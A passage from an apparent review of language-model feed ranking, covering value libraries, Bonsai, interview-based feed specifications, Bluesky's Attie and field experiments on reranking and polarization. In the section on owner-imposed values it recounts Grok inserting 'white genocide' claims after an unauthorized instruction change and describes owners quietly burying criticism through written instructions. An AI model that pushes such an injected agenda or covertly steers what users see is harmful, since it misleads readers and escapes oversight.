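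The researchers interviewed 12 American X users while they tried the extension. Each person began with the values from one of the six systems behind the library and didn't know there were more. After reordering their feeds a few times, they got the full list. Ten of the 12 preferred it, partly because they found some values ambiguous and the longer list often had one closer to what they meant. One participant's first attempt produced a lot of political posts, so they worked out which settings might be responsible and changed them. Another noticed "obedient" on the list, thought of "trad wife" videos, and decided against using it. Everyone tried the full list second, after some practice, which may have made it seem easier to use.

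Kolluri and colleagues gave 44 of their 257 participants the full library of values and each of the others a single value system. Everyone had ten minutes to adjust their feed. People with the full library used 49% of its values on average, or about 38, though this varied widely. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' slider experiment, people were worse at recognizing their own feed once they had changed more than one value, so someone with 38 settings may feel in control without being able to tell what most of them do.

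People mainly asked for useful and pleasant posts. Among those with the full library, 89% adjusted "Knowledge, informativeness", mostly upward, and about three-quarters adjusted "Wisdom", "Usefulness" and "Helpful". "Cheerful" had an average weight of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. People most often turned down "Spam, Reposts, Bots" and "Collectivism" (43% each) and "Adherence to norms" (41%). Knowledge and collectivism were among the five values shown at the start, which probably increased their use. Still, 32% of people adjusted even the least popular value, "Committing", which supports the case for a long list.

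Kolluri and colleagues argue that the full library of 78 values let people be more precise. People who had only the value system containing "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. The researchers suggest that the second group expressed the same wish through narrower values such as "Tolerance" and "Broadminded". This is plausible, but people with 78 values to look through may instead have paid less attention to each one.

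The researchers got better evidence by asking participants an open question about which values they had wanted but couldn't find. Among people with a single system, 84 answers named something missing, and two members of the team agreed that the full library covered 55 of those requests. A researcher who picks one respected theory of values will therefore probably leave out much of what users want. However, the experiment compared people's choices, not how much they liked the resulting feeds.

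### Describing a feed in one's own words

A list, however long, contains only what its makers thought of. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, let Bluesky users describe a whole feed in ordinary language. The system works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** The user describes the feed, for example as thoughtful posts from climate policy experts. GPT-4o drafts a list of sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, along with short instructions about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of it.
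2. **Sourcing.** The software collects posts from the past 96 hours, up to 100 from each source.
3. **Curating.** GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the instructions and removes any that score 0.
4. **Ranking.** The software orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using a balance that the user picks from four presets.

In the last stage, the researchers used a weighted Borda count. Each post gets points for its rank on each of the three measures, and the software multiplies the points by the weights and adds them up. Because only ranks count, a measure whose raw scores vary widely doesn't automatically dominate the others, as it can when a platform adds raw scores.

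Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. They found new material, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, and felt more in control. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found tiring. Participants also wanted to see how the system made its choices before they trusted it. El Malki and colleagues see promise in combining stated intentions with engagement signals, which would take less work from users.

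All but one of the participants were academics, who write precise descriptions for a living, so the general public would probably find the task harder. Use also varied, with one person loading their feeds about eight times a week and another 264 times.

Seven annotators checked the scoring by comparing 420 posts with the users' written instructions. They judged that 70% of the posts were relevant, 16% were irrelevant, and 7% should have been excluded. At that rate, a feed of 30 posts would contain about two that its user had asked not to see. The check measured how well the system followed the instructions, but not whether the instructions described what the users wanted.

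### An interview before the feed

People often leave out things that matter to them when they describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap. One participant asked for sports news and got a feed mostly about soccer, which they disliked. Another asked for news about "my community" without saying where it was.

To solve this, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5, interview the user. It asks one question at a time, first about the feed's purpose, then about its topics, and finally about the tone and other qualities of its posts. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The interview moves to the next stage when GPT-5 judges the answers sufficient. In the two cases above, it asked which leagues the sports fan followed and which region the other person lived in (northeast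 Ohio).

The model then writes a specification, which the user can correct. It describes what a post needs to earn each range of scores, from 0.8 to 1 for the best posts down to 0 for posts to avoid. GPT-5 uses it in two steps, first discarding posts that are clearly irrelevant or unwanted and then rating the rest. When the researchers tried combining the steps, posts on forbidden topics could get high ratings because they met the user's other wishes, a weakness that weighted sums share.

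Popowski and colleagues tested the interview on 400 people. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed in their own way. Half then went through the interview. The other half, included because people might do better on any second attempt, read advice to consider purpose, topics, feelings and things to avoid, then wrote a second description. Participants then saw the top 20 posts from their first and second feeds side by side, in random order.

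| | Interview | Second written description |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview improved people's feeds modestly. People liked 56% of the posts in their interview feeds, compared with 50% in their first feeds, and disliked 22% instead of 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. The written advice made no significant difference, and several people in that group could hardly tell their two feeds apart. People also found the interview less frustrating than the writing task, though some complained about waiting for the model's questions.

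Too much detail could also make a feed worse. Some participants found the interview version repetitive, and a *Star Wars* fan got fewer posts about *Star Wars* because other preferences had diluted the main one. A few people got no posts. The system chose from at most 20,000 stored posts, about 0.6% of what Bluesky's users publish in a day, so a narrow request could easily have no matches.

Searching more posts would take longer, and GPT-5 already needed several minutes to rate posts for one feed, mostly because it had to check at least 10,000 for relevance. That was acceptable in an experiment, where the first feed could be processed while participants prepared the second, but it is far too slow for someone opening an app. Popowski and colleagues suggest using vectors to find likely matches and training smaller models to rate them.

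### The model as a co-author

Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues think this saved effort. They also acknowledge that people form preferences during the conversation, so the suggestions help create the preferences that the interview is supposed to uncover.

One participant initially asked for unbiased, reliable news. The interview produced a specification that favoured American news with a calm tone and a link to a source. It penalized long strings of statistics, culture-war framing and appeals to readers to contact their representatives. The participant may have wanted all of this, but the initial request didn't mention advocacy. Under the specification, a post urging people to call their representative about a housing bill would rank lower, even though such posts are an ordinary part of democratic politics.

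In another interview, the model asked what the user wanted to avoid and gave "strong political rants about health policy" as one example. Someone who pastes such a list into their answer has accepted a political choice that the model offered. If millions of people built feeds with the same interviewer, their personal specifications could contain similar exclusions. Nobody has tested this at scale, but researchers could easily check by varying the examples at random and comparing the resulting specifications.

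### Attie on Bluesky

In March 2026, Bluesky turned the idea of describing a feed in words into a commercial product called Attie, which uses Anthropic's Claude models. Jay Graber, who had just stepped down as the company's chief executive to work on new projects, and Paul Frazee, its chief technology officer, announced the app at a conference in Vancouver. A user might type "posts about folklore, mythology, and traditional music, especially Celtic traditions," an example from O'Brien's *Bluesky’s new app is an AI for customizing your feed* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Bluesky introduces Attie* (2026), people sign in with their Bluesky account, and the assistant may already have information about their interests from their public activity.

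Graber wrote that "the coding agent builds the feed you described", as quoted in heise's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*. Whether a language model also reads each post is unclear, as it is for Facebook's written requests. A program that only searches for certain words and accounts could build a Celtic music feed, but it couldn't identify political arguments that are free of contempt.

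Attie is optional and separate from the Bluesky app. At launch it was open only to invited testers, with a waiting list for everyone else. Bluesky has since widened Attie's purpose. In July it added Quests, a mode for researching trends and communities on the network, as reported in Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026). In October it added tools for making websites, quizzes and games. UA.News' *Bluesky expands Attie for AI-created websites and games*, which relays a TechCrunch report, still calls Attie experimental and says users will be able to connect their own AI models.

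The reaction on Bluesky was hostile. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, quotes users who replied "Thanks, we're good" and asked how to block the AI. Many had seen Bluesky as a refuge from AI, especially after the company said in November 2024 that it had "no intention" of training AI models on users' posts. Using a model to read posts and build a feed differs from training a model on them, but people who object to AI in general may not care about the difference.

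The October update revived the criticism. Users dug up posts from 2025 in which Bluesky had mocked other companies for adding unwanted AI features, according to *On Attie, atproto, and AI*, by the developer who writes as dame.is. The developer thinks the critics overreacted, and adds that neither the worst fears nor the best hopes about Attie have come true. Angry replies are a poor guide to what most users think, since indifferent people rarely write, but they show that a tool can offer people more control over their feeds and still annoy many of them.

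### When a reader asks for more hostility

A user could ask these tools for "the most infuriating things the other party said today" as easily as for folk music. A language model would probably find such posts better than a ranker trained on clicks, because it can look for contempt directly. Some models might refuse, as one of Ghasemian and colleagues' models often did with openly partisan requests, but the user could switch to another.

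Personal choice can conflict with a societal goal. For example, Jia and colleagues wrote their instructions to reduce partisan animosity, but a user can reverse them by changing one word.

Users may have good reasons to ask for hostile posts. A reporter who covers political violence needs to see threats, and members of a targeted group may want to know what others are saying about them. But someone who enjoys being angry might make the request in the same words. A platform that refused all of these requests would hide posts the reporter needs, but accepting them all would mean giving up on reducing hostility in the feeds of the readers it most wanted to reach.

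A calmer feed partly benefits people other than its reader, so users choosing for themselves will tend to undervalue those benefits. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 users choose a calmer feed, and the 50 who keep their old feeds are the people who send threats to election workers. The election workers may get as many threats as before.

The choices in Alexandria's experiment loosely fit this account. People put far more weight on usefulness and cheerfulness than on "Equality" (0.07) or "Tolerance" (0.13), though they gave "Care, compassion, empathy" an average of 0.30. This suggests that a feed built from personal wishes will contain some values that are good for society and neglect others, not that most people want hostility.

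Kolluri and colleagues also warn of filter bubbles based on values. Conservatives and liberals tend to hold different values, so a person who asks to see only posts that reflect their own could see less from the other side without mentioning politics. Popowski and colleagues add that some people would use these tools to avoid the news completely.

Popowski and colleagues also worry that someone could publish a custom feed that gathers posts from members of a vulnerable group and so directs harassers to them. This could expose even people with few followers who never expected an audience. They propose a privacy setting that would let anyone read and follow an account but stop programs from collecting its posts. A determined harasser could still find the posts by hand, but it would take much more work.

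### The case for letting users decide

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and colleagues argue that existing recommenders have moral faults that better weights won't fix. The constant surveillance platforms need to predict people's behaviour concentrates power in a few companies, reduces people to what they click on, and weakens their ability to direct their own attention. Lazar and colleagues propose that language-model agents instead find and select posts according to preferences and values that people state in their own words.

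The argument that clicks are a poor guide to what users want is persuasive. One of Alexandria's interviewees tried to stay with the accounts they followed but often drifted to the recommended feed, which they called a "time drain". A model trained on that person's behaviour would predict that they liked it. A written instruction lets them ask for something different from what their clicks suggest.

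The argument about surveillance is less certain. An agent could work from a short statement, without any browsing history, but Bonsai's participants found that stating their preferences took effort, and companies will be tempted to spare people this effort by inferring preferences from their data. Attie already uses its users' public activity. A detailed statement of someone's values may also reveal more than a list of likes, and unless the model runs on the user's device, the statement usually goes to another company.

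Power could also move from the platform to the company that makes the model, which would then influence what people ask for and how the system interprets it. Lazar and colleagues recognize other obstacles, including computing costs and posts written to manipulate the agent. Letting users connect their own models, as Bluesky plans for Attie, would at least allow them to switch models.

User control also has a simpler moral advantage. Nobody elected the researchers who defined antidemocratic attitudes or the executives who set a platform's weights. We normally let adults choose angry newspapers or books, and choosing an angry feed is a similar decision.

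### The case for a shared default

Most people will never write a specification. Even Bonsai's volunteers, who had a personal introduction and $50 each, found the work demanding. If 5% of users change their settings, whoever writes the platform's default decides what the feed favours for the other 95%.

A shared default also reaches people who would never seek out a calmer feed. It gives the public one specification to read and debate instead of millions of private ones. If the default is harmful, researchers can measure the harm and critics know whom to blame.

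The usual compromise is a default that users can change. Popowski and colleagues suggest that a feed builder could recommend "nutritious" options, such as informative posts with less partisan animosity, and leave the decision to the user. Kolluri and colleagues want platforms to nudge people toward more varied material. These measures would help people who are careless about their feeds more than people who are determined to be angry. To change the second group's feeds, a platform would have to override their choice, and it would need a much stronger justification than most users' preference for something else.

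Such a justification is easier to give for threats of violence than for rudeness, because platforms already remove threats regardless of what their users want to see. For posts that are legal and permitted but hostile, a default that users can change seems the most that a platform can defend. Its effect will depend on how many hostile readers keep it.

### Values imposed by an owner or a government

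Whoever can set a feed's default to promote democratic values can also set it to promote their own interests. To bury criticism of the government, the owner of a ranker trained on clicks would first need a way to detect that criticism, which used to mean collecting examples and training a classifier. With a language model, the owner can describe the criticism in a sentence. The change could take minutes, and users might not notice it because no posts would disappear.

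A change to a model's written instructions can take effect quickly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. People noticed at once because the answers were so far off topic. A ranker that moved certain posts down by 20 places would be much harder to catch.

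Governments can write values into rankings too. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy". The rules also require them to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. User controls can therefore exist alongside state-imposed values, so their presence alone doesn't show who chose the values behind a ranking.

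After the Grok incident, xAI promised to publish the chatbot's instructions. A written specification is well suited to publication because ordinary people can read a sentence about hostility but not a million numerical weights. Publication would be more useful with a record of every change and its author. Unless auditors could inspect the live system, outsiders would still have to trust that the published text is the one in use, as they do with X's published code.

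Outsiders could also test a ranker without seeing its instructions, by submitting pairs of posts that differ only in the party or politician they criticize and comparing how far the ranker lowers each one. A consistent gap would be evidence of bias, though it wouldn't show whether the cause was an instruction, the model or the behaviour of earlier readers.

Kolluri and colleagues ask who should maintain a shared library of values. A committee could review each proposed value for accuracy and suitability, as in some open-source software projects, or the library could accept anything that didn't break a short set of rules. A committee can keep out a value called "patriotism" that is defined as loyalty to the president, but a government or owner could pressure its members. An open library is harder for any one group to control but would probably contain more bad definitions. The researchers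 don't choose between the two or settle who should decide when two values are similar enough to merge.

The strongest protection is probably the ability to switch to another ranker, because an owner who imposes unpopular values then risks losing users. But switching protects only people who notice that something is wrong, and it does not help the public as a whole if others keep reading the altered feed.

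## Effects on the people who read reranked feeds

Only a few experiments have measured how reranked feeds affect their readers. They focus on affective polarization and range from a single session with a prepared feed to several months on three platforms.

### A prepared feed in six arrangements

Jia and colleagues scored a prepared set of political posts by hand for antidemocratic attitudes. They then randomly divided 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans into seven groups. Three groups saw feeds that used the scores to move the most antidemocratic posts to the bottom, hide them behind a content warning, or replace them with pro-democratic ones. Three more saw posts ordered by engagement, ordered by time, or alternating between liberal and conservative sources. The last group took the survey without seeing a feed.

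The researchers measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person's answer lies from the average). Moving antidemocratic posts to the bottom of the feed reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 compared with the engagement-based feed, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means a randomly chosen reader of the reranked feed would express less animosity than a randomly chosen reader of the engagement-based feed about 57% of the time.

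Both feeds worked for liberals and conservatives. Neither reduced people's engagement, made the experience seem worse to them, or made them feel that free speech was under threat.

The team repeated the test on 558 people, using GPT-4's scores instead of its own. Moving the worst posts down the feed reduced partisan animosity again, by 0.25.

The match is encouraging but less exact than it looks. If the seven groups in the first experiment were about equal in size, each had just under 200 people, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about 0.05 to 0.45. Participants also read only political posts and answered the survey immediately afterwards. In a real feed, the same insults would appear among posts that have nothing to do with politics.

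### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested reranking on people's own X feeds. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the study in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The preprint gives the effects to two decimal places, while the published abstract rounds the change on the feeling thermometer to two points.

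The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans between July 7 and August 14, 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. They ran two trials at the same time, each with its own control group. One trial, with 727 people, reduced exposure to posts that express antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity (AAPA posts), and the other, with 529 people, increased it.

For three days, everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the software pushed AAPA posts far down the feeds of one treatment group and inserted an AAPA post at a random position about once every 30 posts in the feeds of the other. It took the inserted posts from the feeds of all the other participants and chose ones that matched the reader's politics. Compared with their control groups, people in the reduction trial saw 91.2% fewer AAPA posts and people in the increase trial saw 23.1% more.

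Participants rated their feelings toward the other party before the experiment and the day after it. Surveys also appeared in the feed as yellow posts with a slider. The table shows the difference from the control group on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Outcome | Fewer AAPA posts | More AAPA posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
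| Warmth toward the other party, while reading | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while reading | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while reading | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. The final survey showed no significant difference in any of the emotions, so the effects on anger and sadness were probably brief. The effect on warmth did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

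The surveys in the feed partly recorded immediate reactions. In the reduction trial, the software placed each survey next to a spot where X had put an AAPA post, so the control group had usually scrolled past that post moments before answering, while the treatment group had not. Warmth the next day is a better test of whether the feed changed how people felt about the other party.

Probably few participants guessed the study's purpose and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the final survey, 74.2% said they hadn't noticed any effect on their use of X, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, who worked on this study and the earlier one, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything" about the reranking.

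### How reliable is the two-degree effect?

Both intervals for warmth on the following day come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are much stronger evidence, because if AAPA posts had no effect on warmth, two separate trials would both give results this strong in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 attempts.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Based on a pilot with 70 people, the researchers planned for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of two degrees, but the width of the confidence interval in the reduction trial implies a chance of only about 50%. An estimate below roughly 1.95 degrees would not have been statistically significant, so if the true effect is one degree, a trial this precise could detect it only by overestimating it.

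The two trials also produced similar effects from very different changes in exposure. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them AAPA posts before the intervention. Cutting those by 91% removes about 15 a day, while raising them by 23% adds about four. The similar effects could be due to chance, since both intervals are wide. The borrowed posts may also have been more jarring because X hadn't chosen them for that reader. In that case, the increase trial measures the effect of unfamiliar hostile posts rather than more of what X normally shows.

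Piccardi and colleagues describe the effects as equal to about three years of rising polarization in the United States. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it sounds more dramatic than the underlying shift, in which someone who rated the other party at 20 degrees would rate it at 22. It also sets a slow national trend against a difference measured after one week, so it doesn't show that the effect would last for years or that feeds caused the national trend.

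The participants were unusual in ways that probably made the effect larger. They agreed to use X every day on a computer, and the researchers excluded the 26.5% of screened people whose feeds were less than 5% political. Before the intervention, 32% of the posts that participants viewed were political, compared with a median of 12% for everyone screened. Feeds with so little politics would have fewer hostile posts to rerank.

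About two-thirds of participants were Democrats. The code released with the *Science* article includes an analysis that reweights the sample to match X's American users by party, education and race. Reweighting can't correct for the absence of people who use X only on their phones.

The researchers didn't survey anyone later than the day after the experiment. They argue that a platform would apply the ranking continuously, so the effect wouldn't need to outlast it. This answers the worry that the effect would fade after the ranking stopped, but it might also fade while the ranking was still running, as people got used to a calmer feed.

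Jia also answered the charge of censorship, telling Northeastern, "We didn't remove anything." But an author whose posts lost most of their readers might not care much that the posts hadn't been removed.

In an article for general readers, Piccardi concludes that making polarizing content less visible "can measurably lower partisan animosity". The experiment supports this for politically engaged desktop users over one week in an election summer. It provides much less evidence about how large the benefit would be for everyone else.

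### Likes, reposts and the cost to X

In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on time spent, daily sessions, new posts, replies, likes or reposts. They suggest that any effect on engagement would be small, but their figures don't support much confidence in that.

| Share of viewed posts | Reduction trial: control | Reduction trial: fewer AAPA posts | Increase trial: control | Increase trial: more AAPA posts |
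|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |
| Liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |

People shown fewer AAPA posts reposted 38% less often than the control group and liked posts 16% less often. People shown more AAPA posts did both more often. These differences could easily be due to chance, because engagement varies widely from person to person. But a platform that worries about a 1% change in engagement would want a far larger study before accepting that the loss of engagement was negligible.

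The data released with the *Science* article also include two measures of engagement that the preprint's main results do not cover, the number of posts each person viewed and the number they viewed for at least a second.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was much larger and ran for longer. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, which a panel of judges assessed. The organizers ran three entries and two simpler rankers of their own. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one finalist that they didn't run would have used language models to imitate people with different politics.

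Participants installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Recruitment was difficult and cost more than $400,000. About 255,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and stayed in the sample. No one's feed changed in the first two weeks after they signed up, so people who left in that time weren't reacting to a ranker.

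The rankers started on different dates in September and October 2024, and the last survey took place in mid-January 2025. By then, most participants had used an altered feed for between three and four and a half months, although the researchers describe the experiment as lasting six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but the response rates didn't differ significantly between the groups.

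The main measure of affective polarization combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. A negative number in the table means less polarization. The last column gives the effect in standard deviations, with a 95% interval calculated from the published standard error.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | How it judged posts | Effect on polarization |
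|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | Google classifiers for qualities such as compassion | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, threats and outrage down | More Google classifiers | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Add News | Inserted news, up to 15% of the feed | A list of 95 outlets, with stories matched to the reader's usual topics | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
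| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political 20% of posts | Written instructions to GPT-4o | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues | Written instructions to GPT-4o-mini | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) |

Together, the five rankers reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the effect Jia and colleagues found, although the two measures aren't identical. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues report this change in their abstract, but it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

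They also compare the 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 and suggest that the findings may be replicable. The comparison is loose because Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party. In the Challenge, people cooled toward their own party about as much as they warmed toward the other, and neither change was significant by itself. The studies also share some authors, including Michael Bernstein and Martin Saveski, so a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

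The rankers had no significant overall effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even the ranker that added news didn't improve people's scores on a quiz about recent headlines. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. The p-value for lower polarization (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) is about 0.02, which would fail a strict correction for ten tests because that requires a value below 0.005. This correction may be too harsh, since four of the five rankers were meant to reduce polarization and all five estimates show a reduction. Still, the evidence for an effect is moderate and the effect is tiny.

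### FeedSpan and predicted approval

Diverse Approval is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's clearest test of using a language model for bridging, which means favouring posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value. The Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* calls Diverse Approval "FeedSpan".

FeedSpan kept a stock of recent posts from sources such as news organizations without a strong political slant, civil society groups, state governors and members of Congress. GPT-4o-mini rated each post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and its bridging score was the lower of the two. A post rated 4 and 4 therefore scored higher than one rated 5 and 3, and a post rated 5 and 2 didn't qualify.

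When a participant opened a feed, a smaller model found the posts about political or social issues, and FeedSpan replaced them with posts from its stock. If the replacements made up less than 15% of the feed, FeedSpan added more.

FeedSpan had no detectable effect on polarization. One possible reason is that it used GPT-4o-mini to predict ratings, and these predictions were not systematically checked against ratings from real Republicans and Democrats. Community Notes, which uses a similar principle, looks for notes that people who usually disagree have actually rated as helpful.

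The guesses may also have been good and the theory wrong, since a post that interests both parties doesn't necessarily make either like the other. Or people may have seen too little of the reranked feed, especially if they mostly use social media on their phones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The team also changed the ranker several times during the experiment, for example by excluding local politics from mid-November.

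### Time on the platforms and users' experiences

Stray and colleagues report mixed results from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Across all the rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The title of the organizers' announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is more optimistic than these results.

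These overall figures match the combined figures for the two rankers with Google classifiers to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, so they are almost certainly not an average of all five rankers. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who enrolled on the same day and are equally far into the experiment on the same date. It counts most of the control group as starting on September 6, along with the two Google-based rankers. The other three started in October, so the model has almost nobody in the control group to compare with their users.

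The separate results for each ranker avoid this problem. The table shows changes in minutes per day.

| Ranker | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Add News | −0.38 | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval (FeedSpan) | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51 |

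A simple average of the five is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X, so the gain on X is less than half the headline figure.

Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive. The changes were small in minutes but larger as percentages, because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook through the extension and about three on X. Four of the rankers cut Facebook use by about 6% to 8%, which the company would consider a serious loss. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones raised time on X by 16%, while FeedSpan lowered it by 17%.

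The increase on X is still important because it suggests that the platform had not already found the ranking that keeps users longest, as people often assume. A change for society's benefit would therefore not necessarily cost X money. But the extension measured use only on computers, and the researchers don't know whether phone use also changed.

People reported slightly worse experiences with the altered feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. This result would remain statistically significant after the strict correction for ten tests. The measure combined questions about meaningful connections, useful information, negative experiences and content that was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline, lowering scores by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations.

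Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting and that people dislike having their assumptions challenged. Both rankers also added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed political posts to make room. The ranker that combined constructive and toxicity scores had no significant effect on users' experiences, so reducing polarization doesn't always require making feeds less pleasant.

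### If a whole platform changed its ranking

Both field experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so people writing posts had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect that a change across a whole platform would reduce polarization more, because less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would learn that insults no longer attracted readers. A platform could also change feeds on phones, which the experiments couldn't do.

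This is plausible, but some effects would work in the opposite direction. Authors could learn to write posts that score well, and people who enjoy political fights could move to another platform. A small experiment doesn't measure any of these responses, so its result could be too high or too low.

There is no sign yet that the benefits build up over time. Months of altered feeds in the Challenge didn't produce a larger effect than one week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, though the rankers were different. Stray and colleagues mention a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization moved feelings by an average of 5.4 degrees. Most of those attempts were single encounters, and according to the review, they were unlikely to have lasting effects or to be practical for millions of people. A platform can run a ranking indefinitely for all its users, which could make a smaller effect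 more valuable.

### Did the language model make the difference?

Jia and colleagues found the same effect with scores from GPT-4 as with scores from people, which suggests that a model can replace human coders and score far more posts than people could read. But none of these experiments shows that scoring by a language model affects readers more than scoring by a simpler program.

Piccardi and colleagues compared their reranker with an unaltered feed. Demoting AAPA posts also reduces the total amount of politics in a feed. If the rest of the feed filled the gaps in its usual proportions, the share of political posts would have dropped from 32% to about 25%. Some of the extra warmth could therefore come from seeing less politics of any kind. A third group, whose feeds lost the same number of randomly chosen political posts, would have helped to separate this effect from the effect of seeing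 fewer AAPA posts.

In the Challenge, the two rankers with statistically significant effects on polarization didn't use written instructions. But the differences between rankers are small compared with the uncertainty, so this doesn't show that instructions work worse. The rankers also changed the feed in different ways, such as replacing a political argument with a post from a governor or moving an insult down.

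The comparison was even less direct because the rankers had to respond within half a second. Google's classifiers could score the posts and comments already in a person's feed, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored a separate stock of posts in advance. The experiment therefore did not test how a language model with written instructions would rerank the posts that the platforms had chosen for each reader.

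Stray and colleagues report that Google's classifiers also came from a language model, a version of PaLM 2 that Google trained further on about 12,000 comments rated by people. The classifiers can recognize compassion in words they haven't seen before, but they can't adopt a new goal from a written description. Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes the classifiers, helped fund the two groups that used them.

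Training a classifier for every quality has risks. The team dropped its "nuance" classifier because it mostly responded to comment length. In earlier tests, the classifier had an AUC of 0.88, meaning it would rank a random nuanced comment above a random comment without nuance 88% of the time. This was slightly higher than the AUCs of the curiosity and reasoning classifiers, which the team kept. A language model with a written definition might have avoided the problem, though nobody in the Challenge tested this. An engineer could at least have changed the definition without collecting thousands of new ratings.

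Even without a program that judges what posts say, changing a feed can affect how people feel about political opponents. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment by Ro'ee Levy that asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics. It reduced polarization by 0.96 degrees, or 0.03 standard deviations, about the same as the average in the Challenge. Kalra's experiment in India, however, changed the content of feeds substantially and found no effect on political attitudes.

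A direct test would have a language model and an ordinary toxicity classifier each demote the same number of posts in the same kind of feeds. If the language model raised warmth by two degrees and the classifier by one, the test would need about 5,700 people across the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly eight times as many as in Piccardi and colleagues' reduction trial.

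## Biases that language models bring to ranking

A language model can follow a written goal and still favour some posts for reasons the goal doesn't mention. These preferences may come from its training text or its developer's later adjustments, and the people who wrote the goal may not know about them. Researchers have found some of these biases in feed ranking. For others, the evidence comes from related tasks, such as labelling comments or choosing news sources, so they may not occur in feed ranking.

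### Reranking YouTube's recommendations

Ghasemian and colleagues started with the browsing records of 128 American adults, which the ratings company Nielsen collected between October 2021 and December 2022. The records list the YouTube videos people watched but not what YouTube recommended beside them. For an earlier study, automated accounts had watched the same videos in the same order and recorded up to 30 recommendations after each.

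The researchers divided these histories into sessions of ten consecutive videos. They kept a session if at least five of the watched videos and at least five of the recommended videos concerned politics or society, which left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. Many sessions share most of their videos, so the number of people better indicates how strong the evidence is. The main analysis covers only right-leaning sessions (5,965 from 76 people), because left-leaning sessions were scarcer and contained little conspiratorial or extreme material.

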